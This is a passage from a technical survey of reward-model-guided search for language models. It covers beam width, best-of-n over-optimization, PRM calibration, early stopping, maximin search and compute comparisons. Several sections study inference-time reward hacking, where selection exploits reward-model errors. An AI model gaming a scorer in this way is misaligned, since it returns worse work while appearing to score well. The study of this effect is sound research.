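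These results agree with the formula but don't test it closely, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They also did not find the width at which a PRM-guided beam stops improving. At width 4, running one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a single GPU.

They suggest two checks that take little compute before widening the search: comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems, and looking at the margin between the two best candidates. On the biology questions, 44% of the choices made by perplexity had a margin below 0.1, and in one of them a wrong path beat the correct one by 0.009. A small margin is harmless, though, if both candidates are equally good.

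The best beam width can also change within a solution, since PRMs tend to be less accurate in the early steps. *PRM-BAS* (2025) therefore starts with a wide beam and removes a fixed number of paths at each step until the beam reaches a minimum width.

### Over-optimization

Over-optimization means raising the reward model's score while true quality stops rising or falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse how it arises in best-of-n. They convert each score to a percentile u, between 0 and 1, among the base model's responses. If r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the expected true reward of the best of n samples is

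$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

As n grows, the factor nu^{n−1} puts more and more of the weight near u = 1, so what matters is how good the top-scoring responses really are. Suppose the true reward equals u up to the 95th percentile, but the top 5% of responses are worthless and have high scores by mistake:

| Samples | Average percentile of the winner | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
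| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.18 |

The first few samples help because the program can avoid bad responses that the reward model scores correctly. With 32 samples, there is an 81% chance that at least one comes from the worthless 5%, in which case best-of-n selects it.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that the curve of true reward has at most one turning point. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the third case, the peak is the right place to stop, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a set of responses that have both a reward-model score and a true reward. It estimates r(u) from these and solves

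$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

which is the condition for the slope of f to be zero. In the example the solution is 3.94, which rounds to 4 samples.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule that draws one of the n responses with probability proportional to e^{λ × score}. The choice is nearly random when λ is small and the same as best-of-n when λ is large. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between score and true reward for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, the softer rule with a tuned λ earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

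They then trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, to imitate a larger one whose scores served as the true reward. In runs where best-of-n rose and then fell, tuning recovered the peak. Where a reward model's scores conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was not to select at all.

These experiments used scores for complete responses to general instructions, so they do not show how quickly a search over steps reaches its peak. Applying HedgeTune to mathematics would require problems with known answers, and the resulting n would suit only problems and base models similar to those used for calibration.

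### Scores and success rates

A PRM's scores are calibrated as success probabilities if they match how often the base model succeeds, so that it reaches the right answer 80% of the time when continuing from prefixes that score 0.8. Ranking candidates doesn't require calibration, since halving every score leaves their order unchanged. But a program that uses scores to decide how many samples a problem needs, or when to give up on it, depends on their actual values.

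*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compares scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with success rates measured by continuing each prefix eight times. It groups prefixes with similar scores and calculates the average gap between score and success rate, in percentage points. The table shows this gap before and after the paper's correction. The AIME columns combine the 2024 and 2025 exams, and the two R1 models are versions of Llama and Qwen trained on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

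| Base model | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 9.4 | 23.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.5 | 14.1 | 40.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.8 | 8.6 | 35.5 | 9.8 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 13.1 | 9.1 | 47.6 | 7.6 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 11.0 | 8.6 | 50.8 | 6.9 |

Most of the errors were overestimates. On AIME, they accounted for at least 96% of the squared error with every base model.

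The PRM may still have been good at its own task, because its developers trained it to judge correctness, not value. A correct first step on an AIME problem deserves a high score even if the base model will almost certainly fail later.

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM separately for each base model, on 500 problems from the MATH training set. They gave it three outputs, for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the plausible success rates. The 10th-percentile output r is a cautious estimate, which the true success rate p should exceed nine times out of ten. Its loss is

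$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases}0.1\,(p-r) & \text{if } p \geq r\\ 0.9\,(r-p) & \text{if } p < r\end{cases}$$

so overestimating the success rate costs nine times as much as underestimating it by the same amount. Simpler corrections, which convert each score to a new one by a fixed rule, worked less well on AIME because they can't take account of the problem or the position of the step. The near-zero gap for Llama 3.2 1B on AIME is less impressive than it looks, since that model almost never succeeds and a scorer that always returned zero would do nearly as well.

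With a usable estimate of p, a program can work out how many samples it needs for a probability C that at least one is right:

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a 99% chance of drawing at least one correct sample (C = 0.99), a problem where each sample has a probability p = 0.5 of being correct needs 7 samples, and one with p = 0.2 needs 21. If the PRM estimated p as 0.9 for the second problem, the program would draw only 2 samples, and the chance that at least one was correct would be 36%.

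Park and colleagues applied the formula to best-of-n with a maximum of 64 samples. The original PRM overestimated success so much that the program drew about one sample per problem and gained nothing. With the cautious estimates, it drew 23% to 64% of the maximum on MATH-500 and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy compared with always drawing 64. On AIME, it drew more than 90% of the maximum, so it saved little. Both benchmarks are too easy for the leading models of 2026.

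### Declining scores in long reasoning traces

The same experiments included beam search with eight paths and eight candidates per path. For the four models that write short solutions, using the calibrated scores to reduce the number of candidates changed accuracy on MATH-500 by about one point at most. For the two R1 models, it raised accuracy a good deal:

| Base model and benchmark | Fixed number of candidates | Adjusted number | Share of generations used |
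|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 70.2% | 85.4% | 40% |
| R1-Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 82.8% | 87.4% | 37% |
| R1-Llama 8B, AIME | 13.3% | 30.0% | 52% |
| R1-Qwen 7B, AIME | 13.3% | 31.7% | 45% |

Sampling fewer candidates gave better results, as one would expect if strong selection by a PRM does damage in long traces.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) also found in *Reasoning Is Not a Race* that PRM-guided beam search did not consistently beat methods without a PRM on long reasoning. They attribute this to a decline in step quality. As a trace gets longer, the expected quality of its steps either rises and then falls, or falls from the start. A search that keeps extending its paths therefore uses much of its computation on worse and worse steps.

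Their remedy, Z-Score Guided Early Stopping, halts the search when it detects the peak. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a value lies above or below an average. If nearby steps had an average PRM reward of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a reward of 0.70 would have a z-score of −2. This local comparison needs no calibration, because it depends only on how a reward differs from those around it. Across several mathematics benchmarks and model sizes, the method did better than both ordinary PRM-guided beam search and the methods without a PRM.

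A falling reward can mean that the steps are getting worse or that the PRM is getting worse at judging them. Most PRMs were trained on short solutions and may give low scores to the checking and backtracking normal in long traces. Stopping early could help in either case, but a better scorer would help more in the second. *Value-Guided Search* provides some evidence for this, because its scorer was trained on long traces. With a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model and 64 generations per problem, blockwise search followed by a weighted vote averaged 45.7% on four sets of competition problems from 2024 and 2025, more than best-of-n or a majority vote.

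An ordinary PRM can also be useful on long traces if the program calls it less often. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) started 64 traces per problem, scored the opening section of each with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and continued only the best 16. Average accuracy did not fall, and with Qwen3 8B it rose by 1.1%. The program selects once and keeps a quarter of the traces, so a few overrated openings do little harm. Openings of 256 tokens were too short for the scores to be reliable.

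Long reasoning traces also contain some steps that early stopping could remove. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, found that models typically settle on their final answer to a mathematics problem after about 60% of the reasoning steps. But stopping rules have had mixed results outside mathematics. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey that also tests a range of rules, found that the best signal for stopping depends heavily on the subject. On factual questions, Qwen3.5 4B was right 52.4% of the time when it answered directly, but with two of the stopping rules it was right about 46% of the time and used more tokens. In 63 of 64 comparisons, the shortened reasoning justified correct answers less well than the full reasoning did.

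### Choosing paths that survive scoring errors

Stopping early limits how often a program selects. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, August 2026) introduced maximin search, which instead changes the selection rule without changing the PRM.

The analysis starts with a search that keeps a single path. The search fails at a step if the base model offers no continuation that can still reach the right answer, or if a hopeless continuation outscores all the good ones. Drawing more candidates makes the first failure less likely, but it also gives hopeless continuations more chances to get a very high score. This problem is worst with a weak base model, because nearly all the extra candidates are hopeless. Small risks compound over many steps. If the search loses the right path 3% of the time at each step, it has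 a 58% chance of still being on it after 18 steps. When the search keeps w paths, at least w hopeless candidates must outscore every good one for it to fail this way, which is less likely but still possible. The analysis treats every loss of the right path as permanent, so it describes short solutions better than traces in which the model corrects itself.

When several paths resemble one another, a PRM that overrates one of them will probably overrate the others too. Keeping them all then offers little protection. Maximin search represents this with a similarity K between 0 and 1 for each pair of paths, based on the PRM's internal representation of them. To keep m paths, it looks for the set S of that size with the highest value of

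$$\sum_{i\in S} s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}K_{ij}}$$

where s_i is the PRM score of path i and B sets the size of the errors to guard against. Joo and Klabjan prove that the second term is the largest total error the set could have, if errors vary smoothly from one path to similar ones and B limits their overall size. The rule therefore maximizes the worst-case total value of the paths it keeps, which is where the name comes from. With B = 0, it is the same as ordinary beam search.

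In the bakery example, ordinary beam search kept paths A and B and dropped C, the only one that led to the right answer. Their scores were 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.9, because both begin by multiplying 6 by 12, while C has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. With B = 0.4, the three possible pairs compare as follows:

| Pair | Total score | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
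| A and B | 1.70 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| A and C | 1.60 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| B and C | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The search now keeps A and C.

The true errors are unknown during a search, so the program estimates B from how much the PRM's scores vary within a path. This estimate is rough, but on 100 MATH-500 problems it gave 79% accuracy, while fixed values between 0.03 and 1 gave between 71% and 78%. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the program builds a good set gradually, then swaps paths in and out as long as the result improves.

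Joo and Klabjan tested the method with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and budgets of 16 and 64 candidates. The table shows the results for 64, with 16 paths kept at each step. The leading models of 2026 have largely solved these benchmarks.

| Base model and benchmark | Best-of-n | Ordinary PRM beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, GSM8K | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH-500 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
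| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2024 | 5.6% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 7.8% |

Across both budgets, maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 cases, and it beat ordinary PRM beam search by an average of 2.1 points. The AIME figures average three runs of 30 problems, so a difference of 1.1 points is one more correct answer in 90 attempts. The MATH-500 gains, which range from 0.6 to 4.4 points, are better evidence.

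Maximin search was also less sensitive than ordinary beam search to noise in the PRM's scores. When Joo and Klabjan added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy on the 100 problems, while maximin search lost 1.4%, or about one problem.

With 16 candidates, choosing the set added only 0.27% to the running time, because the similarities come from representations the PRM has already computed. It is less clear how much the derivation matters. Any rule that favours varied paths might have a similar effect, and the experiments did not include another beam search that promotes diversity.

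## Comparison with best-of-n and tree search

Step-level selection, whether by beam search or Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), must outperform best-of-n to justify its extra computation. A fair comparison gives each method the same amount of computation, but published comparisons often don't count all of it.

### What to count

The base model's share of the compute includes every step it generates, even those the search discards. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports how many tokens Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated on 23 sets of mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer. The beam search kept four paths and sampled six candidates for each.

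| Method | All tokens generated | Tokens in the returned solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 82 million | about 10 million |
| Beam search | 210 million | 9 million |
| MCTS | 894 million | 7 million |

The second figure for best-of-8 is an eighth of its total. Beam search generated 2.6 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and MCTS generated 11 times as many. Counting only the returned solutions makes the three methods appear to use about the same number of tokens, with MCTS using the fewest.

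The scorer's share of the computation depends on both how often it is called and how many tokens it reads. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, whether the model is reading or writing. Wang and colleagues estimated that scoring adds 0.024% to the computation of Value-Guided Search, but they counted each call as if the scorer read a single token, when scoring a block of 4,096 tokens requires processing all of them. If the scorer and the base model have 1.5 billion parameters each, scoring therefore takes about as much computation as generating. Best-of-n also has to score every response, so this correction mainly affects comparisons with a plain majority vote, which needs no scorer.

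The program must also store the scorer's intermediate results between steps. Otherwise the scorer reprocesses the whole prefix at every step, so it processes 5.5 times as many tokens over ten steps of equal length.

Methods that use the same amount of computation can take different amounts of time. A model reads many tokens in parallel but writes them one at a time, so reading is faster. Best-of-n lets each sample finish independently, whereas beam search has to wait at each step for its slowest candidate. Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured these waits in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter PRM and four or eight candidates. The median wait was about 20% to 55% of the running time, and harder problems had longer waits.

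One remedy is to speculatively continue the candidates that finish early, before the others are ready. With four candidates, this raised the average number of active paths per request from about three to six and doubled or tripled the number of scorer calls. It saved time on a lightly loaded server but made each token slower once more than eight requests ran at once. Jeong and colleagues reduced the waste by dropping a path as soon as enough others had scored higher, sharing computation between identical paths and grouping the scorer calls. In one test on MATH problems, these changes more than doubled the server's throughput compared with simple speculation.

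### The theoretical case for scoring steps

Suppose a base model writes 20 random binary digits and only one string is correct. Rejection sampling of whole responses draws strings until the correct one appears. Each string has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of being correct, so this takes 1,048,576 strings on average, or about 21 million tokens.

Now suppose a scorer returns the exact value of every prefix. The value is zero after a wrong digit and positive after a right one, so the program can reject each wrong digit immediately. It needs two proposals per digit on average, or 40 in total.

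Rohatgi and colleagues express the difference with two numbers. The first is the largest factor by which the target distribution raises the probability of a whole response, which is 2²⁰ here. The second is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of a single token, which is 2. The compute needed for whole-response sampling grows with the first number, while the compute needed for token-level sampling grows with the second number times the response length.

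The gap is smaller on ordinary problems. If a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time, 11% of its solutions are correct. On average, sampling whole solutions until one is correct takes 93 steps, while rejecting wrong steps immediately takes 12.5.

All of this depends on accurate values. If the scorer could not distinguish correct digits from incorrect ones in the first ten positions, the program would need about a thousand attempts to get past them. Such values would also be very hard to learn in this example. After a correct first digit, the chance of success is 1 in 524,288, so eight rollouts would almost certainly all fail, just as they would after a wrong digit. At least one of the eight is more likely than not to succeed only when three or fewer digits remain.

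He and colleagues derive a comparable advantage for their likelihood-based beam search. Their bound on the loss from searching grows polynomially with length, while existing bounds for best-of-n can grow exponentially. These are upper bounds, so they don't show that best-of-n does worse on any particular problem. The result assumes that the right path is always the most likely one. The right token is then always the most probable, so a program with access to the probabilities could find the answer without search.

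### Early evidence on problem difficulty

In 2024, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 MATH problems, using PaLM 2-S*. Both methods used the same PRM, which was trained using rollouts. Snell and colleagues had first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, but best-of-n easily exploited its errors, probably because the solutions in that dataset came from GPT-4.

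Beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-n with small budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 samples, and it often ended up behind.

The results also depended on problem difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the base model solved them. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget increased, while best-of-n did not. In the next two groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

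Some solutions that search found ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others had only one or two steps. Snell and colleagues interpret both patterns as signs that search was exploiting the PRM.

Choosing the better method for each difficulty group took only 16 samples to roughly match the accuracy of best-of-64. However, estimating a problem's difficulty took 2,048 samples, eight times the largest search budget, and Snell and colleagues did not count these samples in the compute used. PaLM 2 is also old, and the leading models of 2026 have largely solved MATH.

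### Tree search on short solutions

Cinquin and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. The table shows average accuracy over their 23 problem sets, several of which are too easy for the leading models of 2026.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one of eight samples right | 79.8% |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% |
| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Blockwise selection, 6 candidates | 71.6% |
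| Majority vote of eight | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and MCTS were not statistically significant, so using more tokens did not measurably improve the results. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, reached a final answer only about half the time.

MCTS has a low average because of one problem set, multiple-choice science questions, on which it scored 31.7% compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0%, slightly above the 72.6% for best-of-8, but it uses 11 times as many tokens.

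Search looked better on the hardest problems. Of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, best-of-8 solved 9, beam search solved 14 and MCTS solved 15. The eight independent samples included a correct answer for only 13 problems, so each search solved at least one problem that no method of choosing among those samples could have solved. The counts are small, and search had the larger budget.

Cinquin and colleagues attribute the overall result to unreliable scores early in a solution. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search has to act on the earlier scores, whereas best-of-n can rely on the last one.

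Some of that decline would occur even with exact values, because the base model can still go right or wrong after an early step. Two other findings support the explanation more directly. Raising the number of candidates in blockwise selection from 6 to 20 more than tripled the tokens generated but did not improve accuracy, which went from 71.6% to 71.2%. The correlation was also higher on GSM8K and MATH, whose problems the PRM had trained on, than on the other sets.

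The comparison sometimes puts search at a disadvantage. Blockwise selection with six candidates generated about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8, so best-of-5 or best-of-6 would have been a fairer baseline, but Cinquin and colleagues did not run either.

### Search on long reasoning traces

Value-Guided Search, published in May 2025, was more successful with a scorer trained on long traces. Wang and colleagues tested it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). They compared search with sampling complete responses, using a score-weighted vote to choose the final answer in both cases. A plain majority vote reached 39.7%.

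| Scorer | Weighted vote | Search and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model trained on long traces, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Reward model trained on pairs from the same data, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Scoring the finished responses with the value model added 3.5 points to the majority vote, and search with the value model added another 2.5. The two PRMs were much larger, but search with them added only 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that long traces differ too much from the PRMs' training data.

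The budget in these comparisons was 256 generations. The paper's abstract gives 64 for the 45.7% result, but the detailed results give 256.

The final vote was essential to search's advantage over best-of-n, which was no longer clear when the program returned the single highest-scoring response instead. The intermediate scores also contributed, since choosing blocks at random and keeping the same final vote gave lower accuracy at every budget tested.

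The best settings used few selections. The search selected one of two candidates for each path at the end of every 4,096-token block. Responses were limited to 16,384 tokens, so each path had at most four selections. Smaller blocks lowered accuracy. Search also shortened the average response from 12,793 to 11,219 tokens. Up to half of the base model's responses hit the length limit, often without an answer, so part of the gain may come from selecting blocks that let the solution finish within the limit.

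The same scorer helped larger base models less consistently. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 128 generations, search scored 56.4% and majority vote 50.5%. With a 14-billion-parameter model and 64 generations, search scored 61.0% and majority vote 59.6%, but on AIME 2025 search scored lower, at 59.6% against 67.0%. The smaller gain may be because the scorer was trained on completions from the smallest model.

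A wider beam can also lower accuracy. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply when beam search kept more than two paths. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B levelled off or declined.

### Using a larger model's likelihoods as scores

Search does not necessarily need a trained PRM. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, had a small model write several chunks of text and a larger, unmodified model score them. The score of a chunk c with |c| tokens is

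$$S(c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_j \big[\ln P_{\text{large}}(c_j) - \ln P_{\text{small}}(c_j)\big]$$

where each probability is conditional on the preceding text. The program appends the highest-scoring chunk and repeats the process. Subtracting the small model's log-probability favours text that the larger model rates more highly than the small one does. Suppose the typical token in one chunk has a probability of 0.80 under the large model and 0.60 under the small one, while in another chunk the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.84. The scores are 0.29 and 0.01, so the contrastive rule picks the first chunk. The large model's likelihood alone would pick the second.

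All chunks are the same length, usually 20 tokens. Chegini and Feizi found that the large model gave longer reasoning steps a higher average probability per token, so comparing steps of different lengths would favour the longer ones.

The experiments tested Qwen2.5-1.5B with Qwen2.5-32B as the scorer, and Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. The baseline was a blockwise search guided by the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The table shows results with 32 candidates. The leading models of 2026 have largely solved GSM8K and MATH.

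| Base model and benchmark | Majority vote | Best-of-32 by likelihood | Search by likelihood | Search by contrastive score | Search by PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 79.7% | 80.7% | 90.4% | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 63.0% | 52.6% | 67.4% | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Minerva Math | 26.1% | 21.3% | 36.0% | 39.0% | 32.4% |
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | 56.0% | 60.2% | 81.2% | 83.9% | 77.3% |
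| Llama 1B, MATH | 36.0% | 32.2% | 44.2% | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| Llama 1B, Minerva Math | 7.4% | 11.4% | 15.4% | 21.7% | 12.5% |

The contrastive score matched or beat the PRM on most benchmarks. Its lead was clearest with the Llama model, whose solutions may have been less like the data used to train a PRM from the Qwen family. The PRM did better with a stronger base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 16 candidates. Averaged over five benchmarks, PRM search reached 65.2%, contrastive search 63.7% and majority voting 60.1%.

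In the likelihood columns, search and best-of-n use the same scorer, and search does better every time. On MATH, best-of-n with the Qwen model fell from 55.8% with 8 samples to 52.6% with 32. But likelihood is a poor way to choose among finished solutions, so this is a weak form of best-of-n. The experiments did not include best-of-n with the PRM, which would have been a stronger baseline.

Search also solved more problems than perfect selection from independent samples would have. With eight candidates on GSM8K, the guided Llama model solved 71.3% of problems, while at least one of eight independent samples was correct on 70.5%.

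Chegini and Feizi matched the contrastive and PRM searches by the approximate number of scoring rounds per response, but this does not equalize computation. The PRM has more than twice as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter scorer. With eight candidates, PRM search also produced longer solutions, averaging 311 tokens on GSM8K versus 173 for contrastive search.

On MATH, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 78.0% of the time when it solved the problems itself, writing 385 tokens on average. When it guided the small model with eight candidates, it read about 3,900 tokens per problem, and the small model was right 63.2% of the time. Reading a token is faster than writing one, but a user who can run the larger model has reason to compare guidance with asking that model for the answer.

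### Scoring and rewriting complete solutions

*PRISM* (2026) uses step scores to improve a population of complete solutions. The base model, gpt-oss-20b, first writes ten solutions, and the program then runs five rounds:

1. The PRM checks the steps of each solution and gives the solution a score.
2. If a few solutions dominate the total score, the program resamples the population, with a limit on copies of any one solution.
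3. The base model rewrites each solution in light of the PRM's comments.
4. The program accepts a rewrite if its score is at least as high as before. Otherwise it accepts with probability (new score ÷ old score)^1.25, which is 42% if the score falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

A score-weighted vote then determines the final answer. The PRM is gpt-oss-20b itself with a different prompt, not a model trained on step labels.

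The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and 120 questions from the hardest part of GPQA. The cost is the total for all three, estimated from token prices.

| Method | AIME | HMMT | GPQA | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 58.9% | 44.4% | 59.7% | $0.08 |
| Majority vote of ten | 76.7% | 58.9% | 65.8% | $0.87 |
| Vote weighted by PRM score | 77.8% | 59.7% | 64.7% | $1.01 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 87.8% | 77.8% | 68.6% | $4.03 |
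| PRISM | 90.0% | 75.4% | 71.4% | $6.76 |

PRISM was much more accurate than a majority vote but used nearly eight times as much compute. With that much compute, a majority vote could have used almost 80 solutions, but the comparison did not include a vote of that size.

Most of the gain seems to come from rewriting. Using the PRM's scores only to weight the vote made little difference. Recursive Self-Aggregation, which repeatedly combines several solutions into new ones without a PRM, did about as well as PRISM on the two mathematics exams using 60% of the compute.

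Some evidence suggests that the scores make rewriting more reliable. On GPQA, most other methods spoiled correct solutions nearly as often as they fixed wrong ones, while PRISM fixed considerably more than it spoiled. It also beat Recursive Self-Aggregation on two sets of programming problems, by 6.1 and 1.7 points.

### Why the results differ

A simplified model with made-up success rates reproduces much of this disagreement. It assumes that one wrong step ruins a solution and that both methods generate eight candidates. When at least one of the eight solutions is correct, best-of-8 picks a correct one 95% of the time. Search keeps a correct step 99%, 95% or 90% of the time, depending on the scorer.

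| Base model's accuracy per step | Steps | Best-of-8 | Search, 99% | Search, 95% | Search, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 95% | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 80% | 10 | 57% | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 80% | 20 | 8% | 82% | 36% | 12% |

On easy problems, eight complete solutions almost always include a right one, so selecting at every step mainly adds chances to make a mistake. The table exaggerates this loss, because a scorer rarely picks a wrong step when nearly all the candidates are right. But the direction of the effect matches the results for the two easiest groups in the PaLM 2 experiments and the averages of Cinquin and colleagues, whose base model already solved most problems by majority vote. When steps are harder, best-of-8 may have no right solution to choose, and search can overtake it. The hardest problems may require a step that the base model almost never writes. If it writes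 that step 1% of the time, eight candidates include it only about 8% of the time, and neither method can solve the problem more often than that.

Scorer quality matters more for search than for best-of-n because errors at each step multiply. Search added 2.5 points to a weighted vote when the scorer had trained on long traces, but almost nothing when it had trained on short solutions. A scorer can also suit one method better than the other. The PRM that Cinquin and colleagues used was most reliable at the end of a solution, which favours best-of-n. Likelihoods worked well for comparing short chunks but badly for comparing whole solutions, which favours search.

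Search should have a larger advantage on longer solutions if the scores remain accurate, as the last row of the table shows. Long reasoning traces weaken this advantage because the base model can notice and correct its own mistakes, so a wrong step no longer ruins the solution, and because PRM-guided search has often struggled with such traces. Value-Guided Search reduces these problems by making only a few selections, each after thousands of tokens.

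A larger budget does not necessarily favour search either. The table assumes the scorer's accuracy is fixed, but a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a wrong step with a very high score. This may be why beam search lost its lead at large budgets with PaLM 2, and why 20 candidates per step did no better than 6 for Cinquin and colleagues. Value-Guided Search uses a large budget for many separate paths, each choosing between only two candidates. Particle filtering does not always take the top-scoring candidate, and with 64 samples it beat best-of-n using the same PRM with which Cinquin and colleagues found no gain from beam search.

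## Guiding a frozen model compared with fine-tuning it

Fine-tuning requires most of its extra computation during training, whereas guidance adds computation to every request. People can also combine the two by guiding a fine-tuned model.

### Where the cost falls

Suppose a reinforcement learning run samples 300,000 responses. Training on a response takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so the run takes as much computation as generating 1.2 million responses. Suppose also that guidance samples eight candidates per step and uses a scorer as large as the base model. Each guided request then takes as much computation as 16 ordinary responses, compared with one for the fine-tuned model, so after 80,000 requests guidance has used more computation than fine-tuning.

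This comparison leaves out training the scorer, which can take more compute than fine-tuning. The scorer for Value-Guided Search needed about 2.5 million completions, eight times as many as the run above, although each covered only part of a trace. Guidance therefore saves training compute only if a suitable scorer already exists or one scorer is used for several models.

Selection also takes more compute the further it moves the output from the base model's. Best-of-K needs at least 20 samples to reach a KL divergence of 2 nats and at least 403 to reach 5, according to the bound given earlier. A fine-tuned model that has moved equally far still generates only one response.

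Fine-tuning a model first can reduce the number of candidates that blockwise selection needs. Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise selection to a model already fine-tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They had trained their scorer without using the fine-tuned model. With 8 candidates per block, the combination produced replies about as helpful and harmless as selection from the original model with 32. Both approaches diverged from the original model by about 5 nats in total, but half of the combination's divergence came from fine-tuning.

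When both methods generated the same number of samples and the goal was longer replies, blockwise selection from the original model beat best-of-K from the DPO model at K = 4, 8 and 16. When the goal was helpfulness and harmlessness, both methods used the DPO model with K = 4 and did equally well.

### What the base model has to supply

Step selection can only choose among the steps the base model samples. Tokenwise guidance, which needs access to the token probabilities, can in principle promote any token, but promoting a rare one requires a large guidance weight λ or a large difference in scores. To raise a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, λ times the difference between its score and that of the other tokens must be 6.9. With λ = 10, the token's score would have to be 0.69 higher than the others. With λ = 2, it would have to be 3.45 higher, which is impossible if scores lie between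 0 and 1.

Fine-tuning can teach a model facts and skills it lacks, given suitable data. A step scorer may also encode such knowledge, but can only use it to choose among the candidate steps that the frozen model generates.

### Changing the objective or the base model

For a given base model, the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their individual values. A program can therefore combine separately trained scorers and change the weights from one request to the next. Mudgal and colleagues added a length penalty to their score for helpfulness and harmlessness this way, and LARA calculates such a weight from a limit on harm. A fine-tuned model would need another training run for each new balance. Adding values this way works for Controlled Decoding's rule but not for the whole-response rule, because the expected exponential of a sum also depends on how the rewards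 vary together.

Changing the base model is harder to justify in theory, because the value of a partial text depends on the model that continues it. Mudgal and colleagues trained their scorer with PaLM 2-XXS, then used it to guide PaLM 2-S on the length task and PaLM 2-XS on the helpfulness task. Blockwise selection did about as well as best-of-K in both cases. This was a fairly easy test, because the models belong to one family and neither task involves mathematical reasoning.

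*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the error of a transferred scorer into two parts:

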